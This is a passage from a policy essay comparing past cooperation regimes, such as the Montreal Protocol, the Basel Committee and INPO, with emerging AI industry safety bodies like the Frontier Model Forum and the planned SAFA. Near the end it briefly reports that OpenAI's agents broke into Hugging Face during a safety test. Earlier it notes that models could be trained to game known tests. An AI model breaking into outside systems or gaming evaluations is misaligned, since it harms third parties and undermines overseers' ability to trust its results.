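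The later phase-outs were harder to explain this way, but the treaty also restricted trade with non-members, which most environmental agreements do not. Members agreed not to buy CFCs from states outside the treaty, and later extended the restrictions to exports and to some products containing CFCs. Since members used most of the world's CFCs from the start, a producer that stayed out risked losing access to most of the market, and each new member increased that potential loss. Barrett argued that the trade restrictions changed the game from a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem.

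The voting rules also kept reluctant members from blocking progress. Two-thirds of the parties can tighten the limits on substances the treaty already covers, provided they include a majority of developed countries and a majority of developing countries. The new limits bind all parties, including those that voted against them. In practice, parties have preferred consensus, but a state that could be outvoted has less power to hold out for concessions.

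The Montreal Protocol relies heavily on data that governments report about themselves, and it sends no international inspectors to factories. But scientists can measure CFCs in the air. *An Unexpected and Persistent Increase in Global Emissions of Ozone-Depleting CFC-11* (Montzka et al., 2018) reported that emissions of this banned chemical had risen since 2012, although official figures showed almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and emissions soon fell again. The treaty, which has nearly 200 parties, failed to prevent the cheating, but independent measurement exposed it without the parties having to trust one another.

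Composition explains much of how the Montreal Protocol began, because a few states and companies produced most CFCs. Trade limits and independent measurement better explain how it kept working after nearly every country had joined.

### Bank supervisors

The central banks of the leading industrial economies set up the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in 1974, with supervisors from 12 countries, in response to a bank failure that crossed borders. That June, German authorities had closed a bank called Herstatt after it had received German currency from its trading partners but before it had paid them the dollars it owed in return.

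Shared exposure brought the supervisors together, but they took until 1988 to agree on a common minimum for bank capital, the shareholders' money and similar funds that absorb losses. The rule, now called Basel I, set the minimum at 8 per cent of assets, weighted by risk. Twelve supervisors were still too many for the hardest bargaining. In 1987 the United States and Britain announced an agreement between themselves and could have imposed its terms on foreign banks in New York and London. Japan, whose banks had been expanding abroad with little capital, then reached an agreement with them. Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, argue that American politicians wanted a common rule largely to protect their own banks from this competition. On their account, control over valuable markets did more to produce the agreement than trust among the supervisors.

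The average capital ratio among large banks in the leading industrial economies did rise, from 9.3 per cent in 1988 to 11.2 per cent in 1996. But the ratio is a poor measure of safety, because banks learned to move risks into forms that required less capital. In July 2007 Northern Rock, a British lender, announced a higher dividend because newer Basel rules would let it hold less capital. That September, its customers were queuing to withdraw their money. Members may comply fully with a standard while the danger moves to areas it doesn't measure. An AI body should expect the same if developers can train models to do well on known tests.

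The committee cannot punish its members. In 2012 it began assessing whether they had copied the rules accurately into national law, and in 2014 it graded the European Union "materially non-compliant" with parts of the capital standard. Peer assessment made the departure public, but the EU, as a large member, could tolerate the embarrassment and kept an exemption for certain derivatives that the assessors had criticised.

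### Reactor operators and chemical companies

Two American industries set up safety programmes after disasters, with very different results. Comparing them helps to separate the effects of membership, inspection and enforcement.

In response to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, utilities with reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) by December, and every operator joined. Its teams, which include experienced staff from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years, watch people at work and give the plant a confidential rating. INPO then compares the ratings at a meeting of the utilities' chief executives. It also shares them with the industry's insurer, so a poor rating can raise a plant's premium.

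Rees (1994) called his history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because operators believed that another accident at any plant could put them all out of business. The law also requires every other operator to contribute if a nuclear accident costs more than the responsible operator's insurance covers. In a pool of 50 equally risky operators, 49 out of every 50 accidents that a member might have to pay for would happen at another operator's plant. In a larger pool, more of each member's risk comes from other operators, but each member pays a smaller share of any one bill.

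Fear alone did not always make companies act on INPO's criticism. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives left. Rees argues that the industry's own inspectors had authority because the regulator could step in. FINRA, the body that polices American stockbrokers and the model for the planned AI standards body, also works under a public regulator.

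American reactors have become more reliable since INPO began. They produced 56 per cent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 88 per cent in 2000, and emergency shutdowns fell from several per reactor each year to fewer than one. It is uncertain how much of this improvement INPO caused, because the regulator also tightened its rules, operators gained experience, and every American plant belonged to INPO, so there was no comparison group. Inspectors also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Neither INPO nor the regulator had noticed the damage during years of visits.

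The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, allows a comparison between participants and non-participants because many companies stayed out. The American trade association adopted it in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The association required every member to accept the programme's codes of conduct, but at first members assessed their own compliance, and the association did not expel those that fell short.

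King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members and non-members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, from 1987 to 1996. American law requires factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals, so the data covered both groups. They weighted the releases by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Members improved more slowly than non-members. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were also more likely to join, perhaps because they had the most to gain from a better reputation.

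The difference in starting points weakens the comparison, because dirtier companies might have improved more slowly even without the programme. But *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) compared members' plants with statistically similar non-members' plants from 1988 to 2001 and found about 16 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution at the members' plants.

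The same researchers found the opposite result for accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) estimated that the programme reduced the chance of an accident at a member's plant by about two-thirds. The programme and its members were the same in both studies, so the size of the body cannot explain the difference. A likelier explanation is that an explosion visibly damages the company's own plant and hurts the whole industry's reputation, whereas routine pollution mainly harms the neighbours. A body that relied on self-assessment could help with harms its members already wanted to avoid, but it did little about harms they could leave to others.

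INPO's members had similar reasons to avoid accidents, and INPO had stronger inspection and a regulator behind it. The main differences between the two programmes therefore appear to be shared exposure and enforcement. INPO was also smaller, and its visits probably depended on there being few enough operators that their executives knew one another. Neither case rules out some advantage to being small.

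### How clubs widened and what they paid

The Nuclear Suppliers Group began as a small club. Since 1993, new members have had to accept all its guidelines and be invited unanimously by existing members, according to NTI. The founders' rules therefore survived enlargement, as the theory of sequential admission predicts. But each new member also gained a veto. China, which joined in 2004, led the opposition that kept India out in 2016 and 2017, although the United States and Russia supported India's entry.

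Patrick describes similar terms in the Proliferation Security Initiative, which the United States launched in 2003 with a handful of like-minded countries to intercept shipments of weapons of mass destruction. Other countries could join by endorsing the founders' principles, and more than 100 have done so. Endorsing them is easy, though, because each country decides case by case whether to take part in an interception.

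The members of the Montreal Protocol had to offer developing countries concessions, because China and India could have produced enough CFCs for their own growing markets to offset much of the rich countries' cuts. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply. In 1990 members also created a fund to pay for their transition, starting with $160 million and promising another $80 million if China and India joined. Both joined within two years. Developing countries hold half the seats on the committee that manages the fund. These concessions broadened membership while keeping the same eventual goal of a complete phase-out.

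The Basel Committee's founders shared little decision-making power for most of its history. More than 100 countries adopted Basel I without a vote on it, partly because a bank from a country with weak rules could struggle to borrow or open branches abroad. The committee added Spain in 2001 but admitted China, India, Brazil and other large economies only in 2009, after a financial crisis that began in the founders' markets. Patrick attributes the reforms of that period, including the stricter rules known as Basel III, to "collective panic", and says momentum faded as members' interests diverged again.

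Outsiders sometimes adopted standards only superficially. In *Governing Finance*, Walter (2008) studied how East Asian countries implemented international financial standards after the region's 1997 crisis. He found frequent "mock compliance", where governments wrote the standards into law but regulators and companies did not follow them. Outsiders had a reason to look compliant to foreign lenders, but they had no part in writing the rules, which often had little domestic support.

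Exclusion caused different problems in the nuclear case. India expanded its nuclear programme outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules and eventually obtained an exemption without becoming a member. Pakistan also built weapons, and a network run by its leading centrifuge scientist, Abdul Qadeer Khan, sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Khan used companies in several of the group's member countries, so the failure was due to members' poor enforcement as well as the group's incomplete coverage.

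Wright (2009), in *On Reforming the International Order*, suggests that the number of participants should depend on the problem. The United States and the Soviet Union could negotiate cuts to most of the world's nuclear weapons by themselves, and waiting for other countries would only have delayed a deal. Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons requires wider participation, because a treaty that 95 per cent of states obey still fails badly if Iran and North Korea do not. A testing norm for AI has elements of both problems, since a few developers could remove most of the present danger but a single developer could still defeat the norm.

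Wright also doubts that broader representation makes bodies more effective, since he thinks the main obstacle is usually disagreement among existing members. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons is a recent example. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that the treaty's 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without a consensus document. In 2022 Russia alone had blocked agreement, which is a risk when each of about 190 parties has a veto. In 2026, however, the five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers were divided among themselves, so a conference of just those five would probably have failed too.

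Most of the same powers still cooperated on narrower questions. According to NTI, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which includes both Russia and the United States, agreed on changes to its control lists in 2022 and 2023. The group has about a quarter as many participants as the treaty, but it was also deciding which equipment to list, not whether nuclear states should disarm. The outcomes may therefore have differed as much because of the subject as because of the number of members.

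### Where AI resembles these regimes and where it differs

Frontier AI resembles nuclear exports and CFC production in that a few companies and states control much of the dangerous activity. But its barriers to entry are less reliable, because a uranium enrichment plant takes years to build and is difficult to move, whereas anyone who obtains a copy of a trained model can run it on suitable computers. The actors that a safety body needs could therefore change much faster than earlier regimes admitted new members. China, for example, joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, forty years after its first nuclear weapon test.

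Standards also took a long time. The suppliers added controls on dual-use goods 14 years after publishing their first guidelines, and the Basel Committee took 14 years to agree on its first capital rule. AI developers release new models every few months, so a standard that took that long would describe systems nobody used any more. INPO shows that an industry can set up an inspectorate within a year when its members are frightened enough. But a visit every two years would be too infrequent for AI, and evaluators would probably need to test each major model before its developer released it or used it widely internally.

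Shared exposure may be weaker in AI than in nuclear power. An accident caused by one developer's model could bring strict regulation for the whole industry, much as Three Mile Island did for reactors. But an AI company might also win customers from a rival whose model had failed, which most American utilities could not do when they founded INPO because they had local monopolies. Those monopolies also let utilities share details of near misses without helping a competitor, while AI companies guard much of what their inspectors would need to see. A government could strengthen shared exposure by making AI developers contribute to a common pool for accident damages, as nuclear operators do, although the developers would first have to agree on which accidents it covered.

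The Montreal Protocol's trade limits and the pressure Britain and the United States put on foreign banks have a closer equivalent in AI, because states can require evaluation as a condition of market access. How well this worked would depend on how much developers needed those markets. CFC producers could also expect to sell substitutes, but a developer that gives up a dangerous capability may have nothing as profitable to sell instead.

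Conduct is also harder to observe in AI. Scientists could detect banned CFCs in the air without the manufacturer's permission, but no equivalent measurement would reveal that a company had skipped a safety test or was using an untested model for its own research. Electricity use and chip purchases can indicate that a company is training a large model, but not how carefully. The finding that Responsible Care members improved more slowly than non-members depended on a law that made both report their emissions in the same way. The same comparison for an AI safety body would require incident reports and test results from developers outside it.

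## Bodies formed by a few AI companies

On 21 July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, including a promise to set up or join a forum to develop shared standards. Five days later four of them, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced the Frontier Model Forum. Like the institute that American utilities founded after Three Mile Island, it appeared quickly, while the government was deciding what to require.

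### What members of the Frontier Model Forum share

The Forum's first projects were cheap for companies of this size. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, the four companies created a fund of more than $10 million for safety research. The Forum also published a first report on red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. A few willing companies can provide goods like these for everyone, as in Oliver and Marwell's examples.

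Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in 2024. In March 2025 it announced that all six members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in their models, threats from people trying to misuse them, and capabilities that might cause serious harm. A trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's, so every member gains from early warnings. A member also gives up little by sending one, because a rival cannot easily use news of a flaw to improve its own product.

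Sharing warnings is close to a Stag Hunt. The Forum's small size probably helps, because six members form only 15 pairs and the others would soon notice a member that received warnings but never sent any. But the members have not given the Forum the power to stop a release or punish a member that skips a test, so it has not had to deal with the harder case in which a company would lose its lead by cooperating.

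The White House commitments, which eventually had 16 signatories, provide better evidence on whether AI companies keep voluntary promises. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored each company on what it publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little above half. On protecting model weights, the files that someone would need to copy a model, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A company that guarded its weights well but said nothing about it would also score zero, so these figures may understate compliance. But the signatories all made their promises to the same government, so the large differences between them must come from something other than the size of the group.

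### A pause that depends on being ahead

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed the company to pause development if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that pledge. Under the new version it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A developer with a larger lead can pause for longer without falling behind its rival. If it needs two months to build better safeguards, it can still release its model first with a six-month lead, but with a one-month lead it will release a month after its rival. In Askell and colleagues' terms, a large lead lowers the developer's exposure.

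But at most one developer can be well ahead of all the others, and in a close race none is. If three developers were level and all followed this rule, all three would carry on, even if each preferred that they all pause. A promise to pause if the others also pause would avoid this problem, since all three could meet the condition at once. Each company would also need a way to confirm that the others had stopped.

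Anthropic had belonged to the Forum with its main American rivals for two and a half years when it changed its policy. That shared membership was evidently not enough for Anthropic to keep a promise that could let competitors overtake it. This doesn't show that Anthropic distrusted its fellow members in particular, because developers outside the Forum could also have overtaken it.

### Calls to slow down together

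In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to coordinate on the pace of progress and for governments to cooperate globally. He also committed Anthropic to accept outside evaluators embedded in the company, whatever its rivals did. The Straits Times reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported a slowdown. Employees of AI companies signed a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*.

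President Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, called such predictions irresponsible. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down. Nvidia sells chips to many AI developers and could lose sales if they all slowed down. Meta, unlike Nvidia, competes with the developers whose leaders endorsed the essay, so its reluctance matters more for whether a slowdown would last.

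Such endorsements would be useful if the companies were in a Stag Hunt, held back only by doubt that the others would slow down too. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a company does best by persuading its rivals to slow down while it carries on, so its leader would endorse a slowdown in either game. A chief executive gives up little by agreeing in public until somebody specifies how much slower to go, for how long, and who will check. The employees' support could matter more than their lack of formal power suggests, because they are among the few people who would know if their company broke its commitment.

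Later that month, Altman went further and told the United Nations Security Council that OpenAI would slow down, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing a common standards body before Amodei's essay appeared, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The idea came from Hassabis, who proposed in July 2026 that the United States create an organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release. He expected industry to provide most of the money, since the organisation would need highly skilled staff and a great deal of computing power.

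The companies first wanted a body with federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but the order stalled. Stan attributes this to a lack of support inside the administration, while 李 emphasises public opposition from Zuckerberg and Huang. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved. The companies are now planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) without government oversight.

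SAFA is therefore small partly because others objected to a public version. If it works well, that would not show that three members are better than ten, because the three companies had already shown that they wanted common standards and might have cooperated just as well in a larger group of equally willing members.

李 lists four proposed functions for SAFA: supporting third-party tests of models before release, setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, specifying how companies should carry out their existing promises, and certifying independent auditors. The working group has not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this work, but some members of the group doubt that it has the resources to keep up. They would like to supplement CAISI's tests,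 though nobody has decided how the two bodies would divide the work.

The third function could be more useful than it seems, because many voluntary commitments are too vague for anyone to tell whether a company has broken them. A promise to test for dangerous capabilities, for example, might mean a week of outside testing or an afternoon of internal checks. If SAFA defined the minimum that each commitment requires, people could identify breaches even before SAFA had any power to punish them.

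#### How far the FINRA model applies

The three companies modelled their plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation for American brokerage firms. FINRA is much larger, with more than 3,000 member firms, and has legal support that the companies' current plan lacks.

| | FINRA | SAFA as planned |
|---|---|---|
| Members | More than 3,000 brokerage firms | Three organisers; terms of membership undecided |
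| Duty to join | Firms that deal with the public generally must belong | None in law |
| Public regulator | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves its rules and hears appeals | None |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Not set out |
| Checks | Its own examiners inspect members | Outside tests and certified auditors; its own testing is under discussion |

Expulsion from FINRA can put a brokerage firm out of business, because the firm may no longer deal with the public. But a developer that left SAFA could keep selling its models. SAFA could gain similar power if business customers or insurers refused to deal with developers that lacked its approval, or if a government required that approval to sell models in its market. Without such a penalty, SAFA would be more like the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in its early years, though with outside auditors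 from the start.

FINRA's rules also cover nearly every firm that could take customers from its members, so a firm that follows the rules does not lose business to brokers exempt from them. A body with only three of the leading AI developers cannot protect its members this way.

#### Who would be outside

Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, would fall outside the first round of evaluations. The standards could cover their models later if those models became capable enough, and SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models are evaluated. This is an awkward role for a body organised by three competitors. A high threshold would leave dangerous models untested, while a lower one could burden rivals that had no part in choosing it.

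A rule that applies equally to all developers can still burden some more than others. Suppose an audit costs $5 million. That is 0.01 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion a year and 5 per cent for one that earns $100 million. A rule that developers must be able to withdraw a model after release would be easy to follow for companies that run their models on their own computers. A developer that had published its model's weights could not comply, because it cannot recall the copies.

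These rules may still be justified, since being unable to withdraw a model is a real danger. But some of the rules that improve safety would also benefit SAFA's organisers commercially, and outsiders cannot easily tell which motive shaped a standard.

The choice of leaders could help with this, because people with reputations outside the industry would find it easier to disagree with the three companies. 李 reports that the working group has discussed Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Paul Christiano, a possible scientific adviser, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so SAFA would need to decide whether he could advise on tests of OpenAI's models. Several people on the list had not yet been formally approached.

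#### Whether it has launched

SAFA appears not to have launched as of early December 2026. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes companies that hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and in late September they were still choosing leaders and deciding what it would do. At least one news aggregator has described SAFA as already launched, but the more detailed reports do not support this. SAFA therefore has no record of compliance yet, and only its design can be judged.

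### More signatories and lighter duties

On 29 September 2026, five days after the news of SAFA's plans, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, but nobody can enforce it in court. In *United States*, Tam groups it with the administration's other voluntary, industry-led safeguards.

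Meta and Nvidia signed the accord even though their chief executives had opposed additional AI regulation. This fits Underdal's law of the least ambitious programme, since a reluctant party can accept a voluntary text. Their signing is weak evidence that a smaller group would have agreed to more, because SAFA's three organisers have not yet accepted any binding duty either.

The accord and SAFA may also add less than they seem to, because states are beginning to require similar measures. California has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois plans to require annual independent audits from 2028. A voluntary promise to hire an auditor changes much less once a law requires one, though it could still lead to earlier audits and cover developers that the state laws do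 not reach.

The Dumfries House Principles of December 2026 are broader in subject and even lighter. In September, King Charles invited AI industry leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland, and confidential discussions followed. Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* reports that the ten principles call for AI to be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and for humans to remain in control. They also say developers must address unintended consequences, including "potential existential risks".

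The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that one principle is for developers and the organisations that deploy their systems to share proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms. To make this a verifiable norm, the companies would have to agree on which harms were foreseeable and what share was proportionate. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) reports that Sir John Lazar, president of Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering, made a similar point when he welcomed the principles, saying that engineers now had to make clear who was accountable at each stage of a system's life.

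The discussions do show the value of a convener who is not a competitor. The director of the Ditchley Foundation, which ran them, said the gathering would have been impossible without the king. Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI, quoted by Associated Press, expressed a similar view and thinks it also helped that Britain is not competing with the United States and China for leadership in AI. A neutral host can bring rivals together without any of them having to trust another as the organiser. This may help larger groups avoid some of the organising costs that Olson described.

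The Open Secure AI Alliance is much larger than any of these groups. Its more than 120 members form over 7,000 pairs, far too many for cooperation to rely on members knowing one another. How it compares with SAFA depends on what each member must do after joining, such as submit a model for testing, report an incident or accept an audit. The alliance could do more for safety than a body of three if it requires these steps and its members include the developers of the most dangerous models. If it requires none of them, the additional members do not extend the coverage of a testing norm.

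### When safety cooperation restrains competition

In September 2026, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He said that AI needed guardrails and that the dispute was over who would write them and whose interests they would protect. Cohere's later conduct is consistent with this position. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that in November the company signed the Paris call for AI safety and security alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google and Meta did not.

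The main American law against cartels is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts generally treat agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output as illegal, whatever the reason. They judge most other cooperation, including most standard setting, under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. aicentral explains in *The “Safety” Cartel* that a court can rule against AI companies under this rule without deciding that their concern for safety is insincere.

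An agreement among developers on how to test models would probably fall under the rule of reason. An agreement on how fast to develop them is legally riskier, because a court could regard it as a limit on output or on the quality of competing products. Amodei's proposal to coordinate the pace of progress is therefore harder to defend in court than SAFA's proposed standards, although a slower pace might do more to reduce the danger from AI.

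Appealing to public safety would not necessarily help. In 1978 an engineering society defended its ban on competitive bidding before the US Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would lead engineers to do cheaper and more dangerous work. The court rejected this defence because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was harmful. AI developers that agreed to slow down would have to make a similar claim, that competition pushes them to release dangerous models.

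aicentral applies these concerns to Project Glasswing, a consortium that Anthropic set up to find security flaws in critical infrastructure. Members exchange sensitive technical information and get access to Mythos Preview, a powerful Anthropic model that outsiders cannot use. A separate analysis on the competition-policy website ProMarket argued in April 2026 that this arrangement could breach the Sherman Act. In Olson's theory, access of this kind is a separate reward that encourages companies to contribute. The same reward can put excluded competitors at a disadvantage, so the feature that helps the consortium hold together is also the one that raises the legal question.

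Microsoft owns about 27 per cent of OpenAI, and both Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have stakes in Anthropic. Two of SAFA's three organisers are therefore financially connected. This may align their interests and make cooperation easier, but it also makes them less independent as checks on each other, because a shareholder has less reason to expose a breach if doing so would reduce the value of its investment.

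In December 2024 American companies also lost official guidance on the legal limits of collaboration, when the antitrust agencies withdrew guidelines for competitors that had been in place since 2000. The guidelines had described "safety zones" in which the agencies would not normally challenge a collaboration, for example where the participants together had no more than 20 per cent of the market. The withdrawal made nothing illegal, because the guidelines only explained how the agencies would apply existing law, but it left cautious company lawyers with less to rely on.

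Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), criticised the withdrawal for leaving businesses without guidance. The FTC and the Justice Department opened a joint inquiry into replacement guidelines in February 2026 and took comments until May. They had not issued a replacement when aicentral wrote about the question. Anthropic has said that clearer antitrust rules would help determine whether and how developers can work together on safety standards.

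### Safe harbours, open membership and public oversight

One reply to the cartel objection is to change the law so that genuine safety cooperation carries less legal risk. A safe harbour protects conduct that meets stated conditions. The International Center for Law and Economics, a research group, proposed one for research collaborations whose members have up to 25 per cent of the market.

A safe harbour with that limit would give little protection to a body of leading developers. If three companies had 30, 25 and 20 per cent of the market, their combined share would be three times the limit. A safety body needs to cover most of the dangerous development, but it threatens competition more as it covers more of the market. A safe harbour based on market share would therefore protect only bodies with small shares, which matter least for safety.

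Lawmakers could instead exempt particular activities from antitrust liability. Congress did this in a 2015 cybersecurity law for companies that exchanged information about cyber threats. A similar exemption for AI could cover reports of dangerous capabilities, failed safeguards and incidents, whatever the size of the companies. It need not cover agreements on prices, release dates or customers.

Another possibility is to open the body to anyone affected by its standards. American law already encourages this to some extent. A 2004 statute reduces the antitrust risk for organisations that develop voluntary standards, provided they use an open process with a balance of interests and a right of appeal. A body in which three developers wrote standards for everyone else might have trouble meeting those conditions. The statute protects the organisation but not the companies that take part in it.

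Companies can also abuse open membership. In 1980 makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires in buildings, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential American safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and paid for them to attend its annual meeting. The proposal to approve plastic conduit lost by four votes. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel group could be liable under antitrust law.

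The association's tens of thousands of members did not protect it from capture by an interested minority. The case suggests that balanced voting rules matter more than the number of members. SAFA could, for example, give developers fewer than half the votes on any standard and reserve the rest for independent scientists, customers and public representatives. This would reduce the three companies' control without requiring dozens of members, but it might make the companies less willing to share confidential information.

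A public regulator overseeing the body would provide the strongest protection. The SEC's power over FINRA's rules gives excluded firms somewhere to complain, and courts have held in some cases that this supervision displaces antitrust law. The supervision also gives FINRA's members confidence that their rivals face the same penalties. A public regulator could therefore help with both the cartel problem and the compliance problem, which is probably why the three companies first wanted federal oversight.

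Regulators can be captured too, especially in a field where companies have most of the expertise. A government that approved whatever standards the three developers wrote would give them more power over their rivals than they could get alone. The regulator therefore needs enough staff of its own to reject a bad standard, and doubts about CAISI's resources suggest that the United States may not yet have enough.

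### Trust, shared interest and outside pressure

Shared interest seems to explain the most routine cooperation. Members of the Frontier Model Forum benefit from warning one another about flaws and misuse, and would have reason to do so even if they did not care about one another's success. The small number of members helped them set up the Forum quickly, but they have mainly used it for tasks that do not require any of them to give up a lead.

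Outside pressure better explains when the companies acted. The Forum came within days of a promise to the White House. The plan for SAFA took its present form after the White House told the companies to find common ground, and the president's office convened the accord. SAFA's organisers were also working amid serious incidents. In one, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, during a safety test.

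There is little sign so far that the companies trust one another enough to sustain a norm that requires sacrifice. Clear evidence would be a company delaying a valuable model while a fellow member was free to overtake it, with no law or recent accident forcing the delay. Altman's statement that OpenAI would slow down comes closest, but it followed the Hugging Face intrusion, so concern about OpenAI's own systems could explain it without any confidence in its rivals. Anthropic's revised policy makes restraint conditional on having a lead over competitors, which requires less trust in them. SAFA's plan for outside tests and certified auditors also assumes that the companies will not want to rely on one another's word alone.

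If pressure matters this much, the companies could cooperate less when it eases. SAFA's three organisers are continuing without federal oversight for now, partly because governments and the public are alarmed. The laws in California, New York and Illinois may do more to keep them committed than the familiarity that comes with being a group of only three companies.

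## Small oversight boards and outside evaluators

Companies that don't trust one another's claims may still trust someone with no stake in their competition. A few directors, trustees or resident evaluators could monitor each developer from inside, so that its rivals would only have to trust these overseers' judgement. Such bodies usually have two to ten members, who have little to gain by free-riding on one another. The greater danger is that they depend on the company they oversee for their information, their seats and sometimes their income.

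### Board size and the quality of decisions

The best-known evidence for small boards comes from studies of companies. Yermack (1996), in *Higher market valuation of companies with a small board of directors*, compared 452 large American industrial companies from 1984 to 1991. Those with smaller boards had a higher Tobin's Q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the replacement cost of its assets. The association held after he controlled for company size, industry, growth prospects and insider share ownership. An earlier version of the study, *The Superior Performance of Companies with Small Boards of Directors*, covered 792 companies and found that value fell as boards grew from four directors to ten, then levelled off.

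Yermack thought small boards might be better at monitoring top managers, which is also the job of an AI oversight board. But companies choose their own boards, so low company value could be a cause of large boards rather than a result. A company in trouble may add directors to reassure its creditors or bring in expertise. Researchers who studied nearly 7,000 privately held Danish companies avoided this problem by using the number of children each chief executive had. Chief executives with more children tended to have larger boards, because relatives sat on them, and family size is unlikely to depend on how well the company is doing. They found that extra directors slightly harmed companies with boards of six or more, but not those with boards of three to five.

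Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2008), in *Boards*, used about 8,000 annual observations of American companies from 1992 to 2001 and found that value was highest in companies with very small or very large boards. Complex companies (those that were large, indebted or active in several lines of business) were worth more if they had larger boards, while simple companies with larger boards were worth less. Outside directors accounted for the difference. But they also found some evidence that companies that spend heavily on research are worth more when insiders hold a larger share of the seats. A frontier developer is complex and spends heavily on research, so it might benefit from both outsiders' advice and insiders' knowledge.

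These findings are again only associations, since companies chose their own boards and many other things affect company results. Market value is also a doubtful measure of how well an AI safety board works, because directors who held back a profitable but dangerous model might lower the share price by doing their job well.

An experiment on monetary policy avoids reverse causation. Blinder and Morgan (2008), in *Leadership in Groups*, had students act as a central bank and set interest rates in a simulated economy. According to Newswise's *Study suggests role of chief economist may be inflated*, they recruited 200 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in macroeconomics and assigned them to groups of four or eight. The groups of eight did very slightly better, but the difference was often not statistically significant, and groups with a designated leader did no better than those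 without one. Size therefore seems to matter little when everybody has the same information and wants the same result, but overseers of an AI company often have different information and different goals.

### What four AI bodies can see and stop

| Body | Members | Who appoints and removes them | What they can see | What they can stop | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board, November 2023 | 6 | The board itself | Mostly what management told them | Anything, in law | Dismissed the chief executive, who was back within five days |
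| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | 4 in late 2025 | The board of the OpenAI Foundation | Safety evaluations before major releases | A release | No publicly known veto by late 2025 |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | 5 seats, 4 filled in October 2026 | The trustees, in consultation with Anthropic | Advance notice of some major decisions | Nothing directly; it elects and removes most directors | No public confrontation with the company |
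| Embedded evaluators | No legal minimum | Each company decides whom to admit | Whatever access the company grants | Nothing, without further powers | Too new to judge |

### OpenAI's directors and safety committee

OpenAI began 2023 with nine directors. Three left by July, and the remaining six had not replaced them by November. On 17 November four of the six dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as chair of the board. The four were a majority only because the board had shrunk, and if any one of them had refused, the other three could at most have tied the vote.

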